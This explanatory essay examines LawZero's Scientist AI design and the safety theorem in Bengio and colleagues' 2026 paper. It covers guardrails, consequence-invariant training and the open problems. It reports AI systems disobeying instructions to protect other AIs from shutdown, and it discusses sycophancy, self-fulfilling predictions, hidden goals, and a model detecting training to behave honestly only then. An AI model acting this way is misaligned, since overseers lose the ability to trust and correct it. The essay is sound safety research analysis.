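A realistic guardrail would probably use a neural network to estimate the probability of harm, and that network could itself be dangerous. If training had given it a goal, it might give low risk estimates for actions that serve that goal. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to build a network with no goals for this job, a design it calls Scientist AI. In mid-2026 Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument for its safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

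They think today's language models pick up goals that nobody chose. The models first learn to imitate the writing of humans, who want things such as staying alive. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which encourages flattery. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentioned experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He doubts that rewards explain this, because it is unclear what the systems gain, but he notes that protecting others like oneself is very human.

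### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI would learn from roughly the same text as a language model, but software would rewrite the text first. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the software would replace the claim with a statement that the website made it on a certain date. That statement is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such a statement a communication act. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter the data as facts. Bengio and colleagues describe what the rewriting must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

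The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. Training pushes the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, which combines the rewritten data with a broad prior that favours short explanations. In symbols, the aim is

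Q(y | x) ≈ P_n(y | x)

where Q is the Predictor, y the statement, x the context and P_n the posterior after n records.

The Predictor has to explain why people say what they say, and the truth of a claim is only one possible reason. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of working. If it works, there is a 95% chance that its maker will advertise it as effective, and if it doesn't, the chance is still 80%. Seeing the advertisement should raise the probability that the drug works only to about 12%, and a thousand copies of the same advertisement should raise it almost no further. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with pages that say the Earth is flat. A language model trained on those pages would start to repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who wrote them.

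### A neural network with a Bayesian target

The Predictor is a neural network, so an inspector cannot read its prior in its code, as they could with the household robot. The Bayesian structure is in the target that training is supposed to approach. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the exact posterior would take too much computation and that the network's probabilities will never be perfectly consistent with one another.

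An inspector can, however, read some of the reasons for an answer. A component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will hold a lorry, and the Explainer proposes "a weld is cracked". The Predictor gives this a probability of 20%. It also estimates that the bridge will hold with a probability of 50% if the weld is cracked and 99% if it isn't. The answer is then

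0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

If the network gives 0.99 when asked directly, training penalises the conflict with 0.89. An inspector can read the stated reasons, and they are faithful in the sense that the 0.89 was calculated from them. But the inspector still can't see how the network arrived at 20% for the cracked weld, or whether that figure is right.

### The program around the Predictor

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, determines which answers to release. If the whole system needs a goal, programmers are supposed to write it into the scaffold, where auditors can read it. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they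 would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold returns "no prediction".

Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the guardrail very sensitive to increases in small risks. With a limit of 0.5, for example, it would block an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It would allow an answer that raises the risk from 30% to 31%, a rise of only 0.05, although this adds 10,000 times as much probability of harm. A designer who wants to limit the number of people harmed would need a further rule.

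The guardrail also assumes that staying silent is safe. Bengio and colleagues say a separate analysis is required for situations where silence is risky, as it might be when a doctor urgently needs to know a dose.

### Training that ignores consequences

Predictions can change what they predict. LawZero imagines a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game to be right. If developers rewarded a Predictor for accuracy after its release, it could similarly learn to make its own predictions come true.

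Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training. The developers fix the data in advance, and nothing in training may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. For example, it could learn to answer "If you published a 90% forecast of a run on this bank, how likely would a run be?"

Suppose that publishing any forecast below 30% would leave the bank with a 5% chance of a run, while a higher forecast would cause enough panic to raise the chance to 90%. A published forecast of either 5% or 90% would be accurate. The scaffold has to choose between them by a written rule, such as taking the safer one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately predicting what would happen if a given forecast were published is still an open problem.

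Under this requirement, a developer of Scientist AI couldn't choose between two Predictors by comparing their accuracy after release, as companies normally do with versions of a product. What happened after release could enter the data for a later version, but only as ordinary records.

The formal definition uses a shuffle of the possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. To show what the same symmetry would mean for a finished Predictor, Bengio and colleagues describe a point that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor's published forecasts influence which way it moves. If a Predictor with this symmetry pushes the point right at position 3, it must push it left just as strongly at position −3. It therefore can't steer the point to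 10, which would require pushing right at both positions. But it could steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

A trained Predictor may lack this symmetry, even though the exact posterior has it. Bengio and colleagues concede that it would be difficult to tell from a Predictor's answers whether its training was consequence-invariant. An outsider with access to the training code could look for forbidden rewards, but Bengio and colleagues have not fully worked out how the absence of such rewards relates to the formal definition.

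### The theorem

Even without a reward for causing harm, training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The theorem limits the chance of this.

The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share in any band. At every step of training,

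probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Training loss | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Chance that training ends in this band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1 in a billion | 5 in a billion | 10% |
| Medium | 4 in a billion | 40 in a billion | 30% |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 10 in a billion | 60% |

R_shell is 4 in a billion. The largest increase is tenfold, in the medium band, so C_bad is 10 and the bound is 40 in a billion. The actual probability is 18.5 in a billion, which is the average of the third column weighted by the fourth.

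The general proof is short. In every band, the share after training is at most C_bad times the share before, and the share before is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once we assume a limit on how much training can increase the dangerous share. If training raised the share in the medium band to one half, C_bad would be 125 million. The theorem would still be true, but the bound would be 50%. The safety case for Scientist AI therefore depends on the arguments that both numbers are small.

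### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Some harms require many coordinated errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares these harms to winning at the board game Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, the chance of winning with random moves is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The 2026 paper applies this to a Predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

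Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption because one network with one set of weights answers all 10,000 questions. Assuming it would repeat the kitchen robot's mistake with its two gas sensors. If 1 Predictor in 1,000 has a general blind spot for slow manipulation and approves every such reply, then at least 1 in 1,000 Predictors is dangerous, however many replies the harm requires. A blind spot that broad should increase the training loss, but R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band, including the bands with high loss.

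An appendix gives a more detailed bound for each band:

share of dangerous Predictors after training ≤ e^(K + M + log N − dΨ)

K measures how well the features that training responds to, such as gradients, happen to identify dangerous Predictors. M measures how much the random starting point favours them, and N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. The last term is large if Predictors in the band can differ in a huge number of ways (d) and few of those differences contribute to the harm (which raises Ψ). With invented values of 500 for the first three terms together and 10,000 for the last, the bound is e⁻⁹⁵⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But Bengio and colleagues warn that the last term can collapse if networks can easily make harmful errors with little effect on the loss. If it fell to 400, the bound would be e¹⁰⁰, which is useless because a probability can never exceed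 1.

### Why training might not favour them

Even if dangerous Predictors are rare, training could still find one. Bengio calculates that a random Go player would practically never win, yet programs have learned to beat the best human players because their training rewarded winning. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no comparable reward for causing harm. Such training could still favour dangerous Predictors, but only by accident.

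Such an accident would be likely if having goals made a network better at predicting. In *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an older discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the model that best predicts the data will probably be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than systems built from rules of thumb. A consequentialist is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. Bengio and colleagues can reply that goals make a Predictor dangerous only if its answers depart from the posterior, and that training penalises every departure.

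That penalty may be too small to matter. Suppose training covers 100 billion equally weighted questions, and a Predictor answers all but 10,000 honestly. Only one answer in 10 million is wrong, so its average loss could nearly match an honest Predictor's. Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to have substantial weight in training, which helps, but the few questions that matter for a particular plan could still be a tiny fraction of all safety questions.

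They suggest that researchers investigate this by taking Predictors with similar losses and checking whether gradients, or anything else that steers training, can identify the ones that fail on stand-ins for dangerous behaviour. If so, C_bad might be large.

Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result that requires no assumption about it. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so the system would be as safe as one that used the posterior itself. But this doesn't guarantee that a Predictor trained with finite computing power is safe.

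### The remaining premises

The design depends on "x is true" meaning what it appears to mean. The data contain few plain facts about subjects like history or psychology, so the network might learn to treat "x is true" as "an educated person would say x". To prevent this, the Explainer must consider the truth of every claim in the data as a possible reason someone made it. Bengio and colleagues also expect facts to be efficient explanations, since one fact can explain many statements by different people. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor answers consistently when a question is paraphrased or translated. When an audience member asked Bengio in 2025 which part of the project might be hardest, he said the meaning of these statements might drift.

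The network might also have learned things that its outputs don't reveal. In the same talk, Bengio said that this could happen, but that with enough data and computing power the Predictor would not give confident false answers. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this problem is only partly solved. Part of the network could pursue a goal while the Explainer's reasons remained coherent and innocuous. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either show up in the stated reasons or require many coordinated errors, and that the theorem covers such errors. This reply is only as strong as the argument that C_bad and R_shell are small.

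Even a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly may be wrong about the world. Suppose a new solvent is poisonous, but nothing in the data suggests this, and the posterior puts the risk at one in a million. A Predictor that repeats this estimate doesn't count as dangerous, because the definition of danger uses the posterior's estimate of harm rather than the true risk. The guardrail would let it recommend the solvent. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise such hazards. They also assume realizability, on the grounds that computer programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. If the posterior had concentrated on a false hypothesis, more computing power would only bring the Predictor closer to that hypothesis.

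Like the earlier guardrails, this one limits only the risk from each answer, while the theorem concerns the whole period in which people use the system. Suppose each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, which is below a limit of 0.02. If these increases add up, 1,000 answers will raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that a system using the exact posterior would stay within the overall limit, and say that developers need to establish this for each use.

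LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, attacks on the data, or groups of Predictors that interact. Someone also still has to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition good enough to withstand an AI searching for loopholes would arguably already solve the alignment problem, though they think a guardrail can work with a less perfect one.

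### Objections from outside

A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 version of the design, argued that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself. It could then act as though it had lasting goals wherever its model of the world was wrong, even if it had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction. The commenter liked the research direction but didn't think it provided any assurance of safety. The 2026 paper partly answers this by treating each published answer as an action with effects, and by having the scaffold choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. But if accurate predictions can add up to a disaster, the assumption about accumulated risk is false, and the theorem can't correct for that.

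*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, another forum post, points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" could include building a dangerous agent. The guardrail should withhold that answer if the Predictor foresees the danger. The post also argues that an AI can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the data would include experiments people have already done, and the scaffold could arrange new ones. But when two theories fit the data equally well, the Predictor itself would average over them, as Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that looked for an experiment to decide between them might well do better science.

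The Predictor would also be easy to turn into an agent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, noted that someone could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the one most likely to succeed. Bengio agreed, and he plans to build agents in much this way. One way he wants to keep such an agent from exploiting its guardrail's errors is to have the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject actions it can't assess. The published theorem doesn't cover these agents.

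Wiblin's summary of the interview mentions a more practical criticism, that Scientist AI may arrive too late because leading AI systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a Predictor on the scale of those systems would cost billions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a role for the Predictor within a larger safety system, where independent checks and human approval would supplement its risk estimates.

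### Whether anyone could find out that it is unsafe

Bengio and colleagues state their claim and most of their assumptions clearly enough for others to criticise them. Testing those assumptions is much harder. They say neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice, but they propose an experiment that could prove them wrong. Researchers would randomly initialise many networks, train them independently, sort them by loss and search for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks within a single narrow band of loss would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

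Finding no dangerous Predictors would not show that the claim is true. Even if researchers could examine 3,000 randomly chosen Predictors perfectly and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are dangerous. That limit is far too weak for a harm like human extinction, and training even one Predictor at full scale would be extremely expensive.

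The experiment also faces technical obstacles. Untrained networks almost never have a low loss, so researchers can't learn what share of low-loss networks are dangerous just by generating random ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how common rare states are. Checking whether a Predictor meets the formal definition of dangerous also requires the posterior, which nobody can compute for the real world. Researchers could use a small simulated world where the right answers are known, but the results might not carry over to a Predictor trained on human knowledge.

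Starting from an existing language model would be cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues think such experiments could provide useful evidence. But they specify that the real Predictor should not start this way. A language model has already learned to imitate people, so the argument that dangerous networks are rare at the start wouldn't apply to it.

The list of research on LawZero's website in late November 2026 included no experiment on a trained Scientist AI. The only experiment it described tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the models' internal activity while they processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence was affected. All the models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and which developers have often used during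 training. A model that can detect dropout might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained, and could in principle behave honestly only then.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). They will first monitor other companies' AI agents and block actions that seem too dangerous. An outsider could test such a guardrail by giving it harmful actions disguised as harmless ones and counting how many it lets through. This would measure how often the guardrail makes mistakes, but it could easily miss a Predictor that behaves well on every question except the few that matter for its plan.
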